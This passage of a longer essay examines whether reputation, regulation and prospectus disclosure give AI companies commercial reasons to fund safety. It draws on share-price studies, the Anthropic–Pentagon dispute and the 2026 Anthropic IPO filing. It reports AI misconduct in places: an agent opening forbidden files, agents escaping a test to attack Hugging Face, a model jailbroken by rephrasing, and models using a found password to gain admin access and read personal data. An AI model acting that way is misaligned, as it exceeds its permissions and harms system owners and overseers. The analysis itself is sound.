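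This is a weakness in the Accord's design as well. An outside auditor gets most of its information from employees, and a board committee gets much of its information from the auditor. If staff are guarded with the auditor, the committee may receive an accurate account of the documents but hear nothing about the problem that worries the engineers. To prevent this, a board could copy part of the Boeing settlement and give employees an ombudsperson. Boeing's ombudsperson reports to the company's chief safety officer, but at an AI company it would be better for the ombudsperson to report directly to the board committee. The committee could also require its own approval before anyone fires a member of the safety staff for speaking to an auditor.

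## Reputation with customers, staff and the public

An employee who distrusts the board's assurances can resign, and a customer who reads about the resignation can switch to a competitor. Neither has to show a judge that a director acted in bad faith. When safety staff warn a board about the company's reputation, they are relying on the board's fear of losing employees and customers.

To an investor, a company's reputation is what people expect from dealing with it in future. When it worsens, customers buy less, recruits ask for higher pay and lenders charge more interest. Liability is what a court makes the company pay for harm it has already done. If a bank sells unsuitable pensions, the compensation it owes is a liability, and the business it loses because savers no longer trust its advice is a reputational loss. Public opinion also includes the views of people who would never have bought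 from an AI company, worked for it or invested in it. If they despise the company, it loses no money directly, but enough of them may persuade politicians to act.

Reputation can justify a safety measure only if unsafe conduct becomes known, people blame the company for it, and customers, recruits or investors then treat the company differently.

### Getting noticed and getting blamed

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 incidents in which AI systems caused harm with the securities filings of the companies involved, and found that the companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Reputation therefore depends mostly on journalists, victims and outside researchers, who notice some kinds of harm more easily than others. Two of the incidents, both in November 2024, involved Alphabet. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes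 to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The first is easy to understand from a screenshot, but showing the second takes traffic records and an argument about what caused the fall.

The blame may also fall on another company. *RealHarm* (2025), a review of publicly reported failures of language-model applications, examined the harm to the businesses that deployed them. Damage to reputation was the main harm in almost 90% of incidents, and direct financial loss in only two. About a fifth of the incidents that damaged a reputation had severe consequences, and often the business took the system offline, as the parcel company DPD did with its chatbot. The 90% figure is probably too high for failures in general, because unreported failures don't damage reputations. The review also covers damage to the reputations of companies like DPD, not to that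 of the underlying model's developer. As in Tsoy's model of the travel agencies, the developer bears that loss only if its business customers pass it back.

### What share prices show

Economists can test the last step with share prices, because investors who expect a company to lose business sell its shares. This is difficult with American investigations, because news of them often comes out over several years, mixed with rumours and lawsuits. British financial regulators used to announce a case only once, after they had finished it and set the penalty, and private lawsuits rarely followed. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) used these announcements to separate reputational losses from fines.

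They started with 341 cases from 2001 to January 2011. They dropped cases about individuals or unlisted companies, cases that had leaked, and cases in which other news or an unknown compensation bill could have moved the share price. This left 40. For each one, they estimated how the share price would normally have moved over three days, given what the market did, and compared this with its actual movement. They then subtracted the fine and any compensation, and treated the rest of the fall as the reputational loss.

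| Average, as a share of the company's value | Harm to customers or investors (26 cases) | Harm to other people (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual change in share price | –2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | None |
| Change left after fine and compensation | –2.31% | +0.43% |

Neither small gain in the right-hand column was statistically distinguishable from zero. A company worth £1 billion that harmed customers or investors would, on average, lose about £3 million in fines and compensation and £23 million through damage to its reputation. Across all 40 cases, Armour and colleagues estimate that reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, but closer to five times the fines and compensation combined.

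Their explanation is that savers have a reason to leave a bank caught misleading other savers, but not a bank with weak checks on money laundering. They also considered whether investors were simply pricing in the profits the company would lose by stopping the misconduct. But misconduct that clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, damaged companies' reputations no more than misconduct that didn't, such as failing to protect customers' data.

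The result for strangers rests on 14 cases, so it could miss a modest loss. Most of the companies were financial firms, and offences such as manipulating a market or failing to report trades have no visible victims. A disaster that killed thousands of people might alarm customers who don't care about unreported trades.

Pollution is a closer comparison, since it can make a factory's neighbours ill even if they buy nothing from it. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost significant market value when they broke environmental law, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, which suggests that little of the loss was reputational. They used 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and could document fines for 148 of them, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *The Reputational Penalties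 for Environmental Violations*. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis on the original data and then on newer cases, and again found no significant reputational penalty on average.

The two lines of research agree despite covering different countries and offences. If AI companies are similar, a board has a strong commercial reason to avoid harming its customers, but little reason beyond the legal penalty to avoid harming anyone else. Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded in a VoxEU column that regulators should impose much larger penalties for wrongs against third parties, because the market adds no penalty of its own. A safety team's estimate of the damage from an AI-assisted attack on a hospital therefore shouldn't automatically include a large sum for lost reputation.

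Some AI accidents would probably be different, because harm to a stranger can drive customers away if it reveals a fault in the product they use. Savers learn little about the safety of their own deposits from a bank's lax money-laundering checks. But when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, every business running similar agents had reason to wonder what those agents might do on its own computers. By the same reasoning, misuse should drive away fewer customers than malfunction, because a criminal's success with a model is, if anything, evidence to other buyers that it works.

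Direct evidence on AI is still limited. In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) studied 120 AI service failures at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Service failures mostly affect a company's own users, so this finding fits the British result for customers but leaves the question about strangers open.

### Safety as a selling point

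Anthropic has long claimed that its mission and its commercial success support each other. Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, told Morningstar that safety is central to Anthropic's brand and that keeping customers' trust is one of its main hurdles. If businesses choose Claude because they think Anthropic is careful, a safety team at the company can present its budget as a sales expense.

Businesses do say they worry about some kinds of safety. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites a survey of 820 organisations in the first half of 2026, in which 55% named reliability and made-up answers as a top difficulty in adopting generative AI, and 53% named privacy and security. These worries are about dangers to the buyer. They would help the safety team whose agent opened forbidden files make its case, because customers don't want an agent reading their payroll. A team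 that wants better safeguards against biological weapons would get no such help, since a law firm gains nothing noticeable from those safeguards and may be annoyed when one blocks a legitimate question.

Sales figures are harder to interpret because they don't show why customers chose a company. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic's customers may have preferred Claude for writing software, or found it easier to fit into their existing systems.

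Events later in the year suggest that quality mattered more to customers than a reputation for caution. Anthropic's revenue still grew by almost half in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz calls the period disappointing and says the company struggled against OpenAI. He attributes this to weaker models, customers' dislike of several Claude releases and an impressive competitor, and also mentions problems with data retention. Anthropic's reputation for caution had not obviously changed over those months. If caution were the main reason businesses bought Claude, a run of unpopular models should have mattered less. That reputation could still decide close contests, particularly in banking or health care, where a buyer has to justify its choice of supplier to a regulator.

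### How customers reacted to the Pentagon dispute

Few safety decisions have had as immediate and public a commercial test as Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon.

Consumers reacted within hours. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported figures from the app-data firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday, February 28, US uninstalls of ChatGPT were 295% higher than the day before, and one-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, when it became the most popular free app in Apple's US store. Its revenue from in-app subscriptions grew by about a quarter on each of those days.

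The totals changed much less than the daily percentages. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States were down only 2% on the previous week, and its mobile audience was still 60 times Claude's. Claude was also already rising. It ranked 124th in Apple's App Store on January 28 and made most of its climb before the last week of February. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude's free users had grown by more than 60% since the start of the year, but that period includes several weeks before the dispute peaked.

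According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, ChatGPT's share of the American mobile market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, before anyone organised a boycott. Google's Gemini gained 100 million monthly users in one quarter that winter without taking a stand against the Pentagon.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes the rush to Claude as a sign that Anthropic's mission and market may be better aligned than its critics had assumed. That is a fair reading of one weekend, but users were responding to a public dispute about surveillance and weapons, in which President Trump had attacked the company by name. It's doubtful that they would reward a three-month delay to fix an agent's file permissions. The Sensor Tower figures also don't show how many of the new users stayed. At the time, Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app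 after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear.

Most of the evidence about business customers comes from Anthropic itself. Its lawyer told a federal judge in March that more than 100 of them had contacted the company with doubts about continuing, and that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year, Bloomberg's Rachel Metz reported. According to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, company executives expected to lose more than $150 million a year in revenue from defence contracts right away, and said one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had already switched to a competitor.

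Anthropic was asking the judge to act urgently, so it had good reason to emphasise its losses. The customers' doubts may have been genuine, but a defence contractor that drops Claude for fear of government punishment hasn't necessarily changed its opinion of Anthropic. The Ramp data for April, the month after the hearing, show no general loss of business customers, though Anthropic might have gained even more of them without the dispute.

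According to Nolan, Anthropic was warning investors by October that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court case ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported that the prospectus also listed "political backlash" among the possible consequences of the company's position on AI safety. One refusal had won over many ordinary users but alarmed customers who depended on the government, so directors have to consider how a safety measure will affect the company's reputation with each group.

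### The Grok image scandal

Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images from photographs of real women, and in some cases children, often in public replies on the social network X. The victims were easy to identify. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. xAI's early responses included limiting image generation on X to paying subscribers.

On January 6, with the scandal in the news, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. The scandal didn't stop the investment, but deals of that size usually take weeks to negotiate, so most of the investors had probably committed before the story broke. The announcement is therefore weak evidence of what they thought of the images, and it is no evidence of how many users or advertisers left. Losing access to two countries hurt the business, but governments imposed that loss, not customers.

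Many of the women had posted the original photographs on X, which xAI owned, so they were users as well as victims. The case therefore doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between customers and strangers. The women could leave X, but that wouldn't stop someone else from editing a picture that was already online.

### Why staff may care about strangers

Many AI researchers chose their employer partly because of what they believe about the technology, so they might resign over a danger to people who will never be customers. Employees also deal with the company every day and know things that customers don't. If a company claims to test every model thoroughly, the employees who ran out of time to do the tests will be harder to convince than buyers.

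If investors expected protest resignations to be expensive, the share price would reflect that cost along with lost sales. It didn't in the British cases, but a bank can replace a compliance officer more easily than an AI company can replace a leading researcher. Georgeac and Rattan's research on diversity statements shows that potential recruits pay attention to a company's reasons as well as its promises. However, an employee who holds shares may lose a lot of money by damaging the company's reputation, and someone who leaves in protest gives up any influence over the next release.

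### Looking safe and being safe

Critics of the reputation argument say it rewards the appearance of safety, because customers see announcements but rarely see test results. Suppose two companies each lose control of their agents ten times in a year, and one publishes all ten incidents while the other publishes two. A buyer who compares the published lists will choose the more secretive company. California's attorney general describes a similar gap between the incidents OpenAI published and those it acknowledged to investigators. On environmental reporting, *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (2024) cites several studies to support the view that investors may penalise companies that reveal a poor record. Candour also carries legal risk, and Anthropic has warned investors that plaintiffs may use its own statements about risk in court.

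Some evidence suggests that companies can benefit from being candid about AI risks. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study which found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had disclosed that kind of risk beforehand. Investors may trust a company that warned them, or they may have marked the shares down at the time of the disclosure, in which case the company took the loss earlier. Many of these disclosures are generic, so a vague paragraph from a lawyer might soften the reaction as much as an honest account would.

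Defenders of the reputation argument reply that some acts are hard to fake. Economists call an act a signal if it lets outsiders tell one kind of company from another. For safety, the act must be worthwhile for careful companies but not for careless ones. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $50 million a year in extra profit. A slogan costs almost nothing, so both kinds of company adopt one and buyers learn nothing. Now suppose a company can pay outside experts $10 million to test each model and publish everything they find. The careful company gains $40 million. The careless one expects the findings to cost it $60 million in lost sales on top of the fee, so it declines, and buyers can tell the two apart.

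Publishing the results separates the two companies, not the expense alone, since a rich and careless company can easily afford $10 million. Similarly, a buyer can learn very little about Anthropic's internal monitoring from its refusal in the Pentagon dispute. By its executives' account, the refusal put at least $150 million a year at risk, which is good evidence that Anthropic would give up revenue to keep a restriction on how customers use its models. But the refusal would have cost just as much if the monitoring had been poor.

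Outside checks can change what companies do. Allmendinger and colleagues mention AI providers that narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made the gaps public. Error rates suit public audits because anyone can rerun the test and compare the results. The chance that an agent will escape its controls is harder to publish as a comparable number, and publishing a full account of how a model could help someone make a weapon would be dangerous. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts embedded outside evaluators in its prospectus but makes the remaining steps of an agenda called "Pacing the Frontier" depend on the whole industry taking part. Embedded evaluators can check claims that customers can't, as long as they are free to publish unfavourable findings.

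Customers who learn of a bad result also need a practical alternative before they can leave. Rolfes told Morningstar that Anthropic has to become so deeply integrated into its clients' businesses that switching would be almost impossible. Investors like this because it protects revenue from competitors, but it also makes customers less likely to leave over bad news. A bank that has spent two years building its software around Claude might respond to an alarming evaluation by asking for a discount, and still renew the contract.

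## Regulatory and political risk

A government can restrain an AI company even when the company's customers depend on it too much to leave. The government can fine the company, pass a stricter law or stop it from selling a model. Analysts and lawyers call all three "regulatory risk", but each supports a different argument for spending money on safety.

The compliance argument is that a company should obey existing law to avoid penalties. This argument works only if a law requires the safety measure, regulators would probably notice if the company skipped it, and the penalty would cost more than the measure. Strictly speaking, directors of Delaware companies must comply even if the last two conditions aren't met, because they may not break the law to save money. But penalties still affect how hard a company looks for its own violations and how it interprets vague rules.

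The early-action argument is that a company should adopt a measure before legislators require it. The company may want to prepare for a stricter law, which makes sense if one is likely and building the measure now is cheaper than adding it in a hurry. Or it may hope to prevent the law, which makes sense if legislators would leave a well-behaved industry alone.

The permission argument is that a company should act safely so that governments keep letting it sell its models. It assumes that officials have the power to block the sale of a model, that they would block one for being unsafe, and that the company's precautions would persuade them to allow it.

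### Fines and revenue

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all impose duties on companies that develop the most capable models. The table compares the maximum penalties for breaking those duties with Anthropic's revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Duties in force since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
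| Maximum penalty | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Compared with Anthropic's nine-month revenue | About $1 billion | 0.003% | 0.003% and 0.009% |

Over those nine months, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 12 minutes. California would have to prove a thousand violations to match the EU's maximum fine. Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum EU fine would be about $12 billion. It takes in $1 million in little more than a minute.

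If a company thinks it has a one in ten chance of being caught and given the maximum fine, its expected penalty under SB 53 is $100,000 per violation, less than the cost of one engineer. Under the AI Act, the expected penalty for a company of Anthropic's size is $100 million, which would pay for a large testing programme. But regulators rarely impose the maximum. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million, less than 0.2% of its worldwide revenue, under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10%.

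New York's legislature voted for maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million before Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated lower ones. Even $30 million would have been less than 0.1% of Anthropic's nine-month revenue. There is therefore a strong financial argument for compliance in Europe, but in California and New York the argument depends mostly on directors' duty to obey the law.

### What the laws require

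Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The RAISE Act will impose similar duties. The EU has postponed a separate set of duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by safety rules, the new date is August 2028.

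In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override them (pre-emption). The order can't repeal a state law by itself. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared five companies' proposals and found that they disagree about what should replace the state laws. Anthropic opposes pre-emption unless the federal law is at least as strict as its own proposal, while OpenAI treats state laws as a step toward a national standard.

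SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework, so obeying the law may not require much. The safety team that wants a three-month delay for its agent could cite the statute only if the company's framework already promised one. Anthropic said when it endorsed the bill that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days, so a new chief executive can no longer drop those practices quietly.

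### Acting before the law does

Anthropic's experience with SB 53 supports preparing early, because the company already published its test results and had little to add when the law came in. The EU, however, postponed its deadline for high-risk systems, so a software company that rushed to meet the original date spent money more than a year before it had to, while competitors that waited lost nothing.

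Preventing a law is harder because the benefit goes to the whole industry. Suppose a proposed law would cost each of five AI companies $500 million, and each company that voluntarily adopts a $100 million safety programme lowers the chance of the law by ten percentage points. A company acting alone would spend $100 million to save an expected $50 million, so it refuses. If all five acted, the chance would fall by fifty points and each would save an expected $250 million. A joint agreement such as the White House Accord can solve this problem if the companies keep to it.

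Even then, the programme only has to satisfy legislators, who may know less about its weaknesses than the safety team does. If it does, they drop the bill, and the companies lose their reason to continue the programme.

### Why a blocked model costs more than a fine

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced it was taking its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) wrote that investors now had to consider whether Anthropic's valuation reflected the government's willingness to switch off its main product overnight.

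Blocking a model for long enough could cost its developer more than a fine. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $122 million a day in the first nine months of the year. If one model brought in a third of that, blocking it would cost roughly $40 million a day, and after about 25 days the loss would match the largest fine the EU could impose. The loss might be smaller, because some customers would use an older model, or larger, because others would leave and not come back.

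A block also avoids several weaknesses of liability. Officials can impose it before anyone is hurt, and the company loses revenue immediately. The AI Act gives the European Commission this kind of power, including the power to have a model withdrawn or recalled, but SB 53 gives California no such power.

But the loss from a block depends on how much the model earns, not on how much harm it could do. A block may also be too unlikely to justify the precaution the safety team wants. A three-month delay is certain to cost the company three months of sales. If releasing the agent now carries a 10% chance of a year-long block, the company expects to lose only 1.2 months of sales, so a board that cared only about revenue would release it. The delay would make financial sense only if the chance of a block exceeded 25%.

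The June order also shows how hard it can be for a company to know which precautions would keep a model on sale. According to press accounts that Roytburg summarises, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found that they could get Fable to give them information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. They took the finding to the White House, and the order followed. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said competing models could find them without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code.

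The government may have had unpublished evidence. But if competitors' models could do the same thing and stayed on sale, better safeguards might not have protected Anthropic. In that case, the company had as much reason to improve its relations with Washington as to improve the model. It sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the order. By October the order was no longer in effect, but Stanciuc reported that Anthropic's prospectus listed the return of such controls as a risk.

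Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, policy analysts who often oppose new AI regulation, argued that unexplained orders would make companies "slow-walk new models", according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. A company that can't tell what officials object to may delay a harmless model as readily as a dangerous one. Slower releases, which some safety advocates would welcome, do little good unless somebody uses the time to fix a fault.

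### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The permission argument assumes that governments stop companies for being unsafe. Anthropic lost government business in its dispute with the Pentagon because it refused to remove restrictions it considered necessary for safety.

Those restrictions covered lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the court's opinion that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. Before the month ended, President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

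On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply-chain risk, which allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work on those systems. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, federal judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's directive. On August 27 she ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government. She found that officials wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). CBS News' *Judge rules Trump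 administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported that her order barred the administration from enforcing measures meant to cut Anthropic off from the federal government.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the government in the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. The judges rejected the retaliation claim because they thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for advocating regulation.

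The rulings concern different statutes, so Anthropic's victory in California did not undo the exclusion that the appeals court upheld. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

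The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that a military can't depend on a supplier who may object to an operation after it has begun. An ordinary customer with that worry would buy from someone else, but the designation also restricts what the Pentagon's contractors may use. The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond this dispute. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association that opposes the ruling, explains that the statute covers attempts to "manipulate" a product or "deny" its use. Anthropic said these words referred to hostile acts such as sabotage. The majority held that motive was irrelevant, while the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had been concerned with deception and subversion.

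If the majority's reading stands, the law could treat a restriction a company openly writes into its contract much like a hidden flaw planted by an enemy. A safety team that wants Claude to refuse more requests would then have to tell the board that the company could lose its government customers over those refusals.

That problem affects only some safety measures. The Pentagon objected to limits on how it could use Claude. Nothing in the dispute suggests it would also object to a three-month delay to stop an agent from opening forbidden files, and a military customer has its own reasons to want software that stays within its permissions.

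### Political backlash against safety advocacy

A company can also lose political favour through what its executives say. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) cites an Axios report of October 26, 2026, that Anthropic was telling investors it might remain a target of the Trump administration and had no plans to change its behaviour. The prospectus does not name Trump, but it warns of "heightened scrutiny", "disproportionate regulatory action" and backlash against Anthropic's position on AI safety, in a passage Stanciuc quotes from Axios. Anthropic also said that officials might take enforcement action against it and spare competitors in a similar position.

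The risks extend to hiring. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reported that the company listed licensing restrictions and action against its employees' visas among the dangers it faced. The US government approved 219 people for skilled-worker visas at Anthropic between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years. If some of them were safety researchers, speaking publicly in favour of safety could leave the company with fewer people to work on it.

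These are warnings about what could happen, but Anthropic's business had done well despite the hostility. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) judged in July that the company was isolated but still arguably in the strongest position of any AI lab, with business customers paying premium prices. Anthropic might have grown faster without the conflict, but the backlash had not made safety advocacy commercially unsustainable.

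A less profitable company might give in to the same hostility. A start-up that depended on one federal contract, for example, might drop its restrictions as soon as an official complained. Its safety team could not use the permission argument to object, because dropping the restrictions would be the best way to keep permission.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics say that companies warn about AI disasters to obtain rules that hurt their competitors. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry, or part of it, steers regulation towards its own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he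 said was damaging start-ups.

The charge is plausible because many compliance costs are fixed. A testing requirement that costs every developer $20 million a year would consume 0.05% of revenue at a company with $40 billion in sales, but 10% at one with $200 million. The larger company could sincerely support the rule and still profit if the smaller one left the market.

Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. The company also pointed out that SB 53 exempts smaller developers. The law's main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. This is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups, but a weaker one to a large competitor that does less testing, because a law that formalises Anthropic's existing practices costs Anthropic less. However, any safety rule burdens the companies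 taking the fewest precautions most, so a burden on competitors doesn't prove that the rule is bad.

The companies' current proposals also support the charge to different degrees. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Anthropic wants a new agency that could block the release of any model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe, including Anthropic's own. Google proposes a body funded by the industry and supervised by the government. Developers would certify their own models to this body, and auditors would at first mainly check whether a company had followed its own process. That would give the industry more influence over its regulator. Meta rejects government review before release and warns that delaying a model "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead.

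Anthropic's response to government action in 2026 is some evidence against the charge that it warns about AI only to gain favourable rules. A company with only that motive would probably have softened its position after a presidential ban, a supply-chain designation and an order that took two models offline. However, Anthropic could believe its warnings and also expect to benefit from regulation, so evidence of its sincerity can't settle whether a particular rule is fair.

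A safety team trying to persuade its own board may be tempted to write a memo arguing that stricter testing rules would slow down smaller rivals. The memo might win the directors' support, but a director convinced by it would prefer whichever rule was most expensive for rivals, even if a cheaper one prevented more harm. If the memo later became public, it would also help politicians dismiss the company's warnings.

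### When the government changes its mind

Political favour can change within days. On September 24, 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Trump's allies were trying to portray Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism". The next day the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, and on September 29 Amodei was at the White House signing the Accord with Trump. A board that based its safety budget on the president's attitude toward Anthropic would have had to revise it twice in a week, although no new discovery about the dangers of AI explains those changes.

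Statutes change more slowly. The EU had to amend the AI Act to postpone its high-risk duties, and companies could follow the negotiations for months. A company that sells in many countries is also partly protected if one government changes its policy. If Congress overrode SB 53, Anthropic and OpenAI would still have to meet the AI Act's requirements to keep selling their models in Europe. They might do less elsewhere, but a developer that tests a model thoroughly for European regulators has already done most of the work.

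The compliance argument lasts longest when several governments require the same measure by statute. The early-action argument weakens as soon as a bill looks unlikely to pass, and the permission argument can reverse if officials decide that a safeguard is an obstacle. A safety team can still use a legal deadline to get monitoring built, as long as its proposal also records the danger the monitoring is meant to prevent. If legislators repeal the law, the finance director will have to consider that danger before cutting the budget.

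## Risk disclosure in share prospectuses

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose its risks in writing, even if no law requires it to act on them. In the United States, it lists them under the heading "risk factors" in a prospectus, a document that describes the company's business and finances to potential buyers of the shares. The company files the prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1.

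The SEC checks whether a prospectus contains the required information but does not vouch for it. Anthropic had to state at the front of its S-1 that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Investors do much of the enforcement themselves by suing. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the filing contained a false statement about something important or left out something the company had to disclose. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, unless they show they investigated the company with reasonable care.

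These claims can be very large. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (Direct Message News, 2026). If the company had hidden a serious fault in its models, and the shares fell to $50 solely because the fault came out, buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion altogether. By comparison, the maximum fine for a first violation of New York's RAISE Act is $1 million.

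Disclosure law therefore does well on the enforcement test. But a company can avoid the claim by describing the fault instead of fixing it. If the safety team whose agent opened forbidden files took the problem to lawyers preparing a prospectus, the lawyers would add a paragraph about it. That paragraph would help protect the company even if nobody delayed the agent's release by three months.

### What "material" means

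Companies must disclose material risks. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Court added that the fact must significantly change the "total mix" of information available. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it told judges to weigh the probability of an event that may never happen against its magnitude for the company. A 1% chance of bankruptcy can therefore be material even if a 1% chance of losing a small customer is not.

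Anyone who takes the worst AI risks seriously should find them material. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. An investor who accepted the lower figure and paid $83 for a share would expect to lose $8.30 of it to that risk. A 10% chance that a patent suit bankrupted the company would create the same expected loss, because an investor can't lose more than the price of the share. Materiality therefore fails the scale test for the same reason the business case did in the earlier worked example.

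The standard can also leave out harm that is severe for the victims but small for the company. If an accident ruined a hundred people and cost Alphabet $10 million, the loss would be 0.0025% of its annual revenue, and its lawyers could reasonably decide that investors didn't need to know. This may be one reason that, as Allmendinger and colleagues found, companies report so few AI incidents in their securities filings.

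### How a warning protects the company that gives it

In 1988 the developers of Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino sold bonds, stating in the prospectus that they believed the casino would earn enough to repay bondholders. The casino soon went bankrupt, and bondholders sued. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 1993 because the prospectus also contained detailed warnings, including that the casino was unfinished and had no operating history. The court applied the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which a hopeful forecast isn't misleading if specific warnings explain how it could fail. Congress passed a similar protection in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, so Anthropic would have to rely on the courts' doctrine for forecasts in its IPO prospectus.

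A warning protects a company less if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018 Google found a bug that had exposed the private data of people using its social network, Google+. Alphabet's next quarterly reports told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let a shareholder lawsuit proceed, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

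This rule probably explains some of the frankest wording in Anthropic's filing. The company wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). In one incident, a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, then changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

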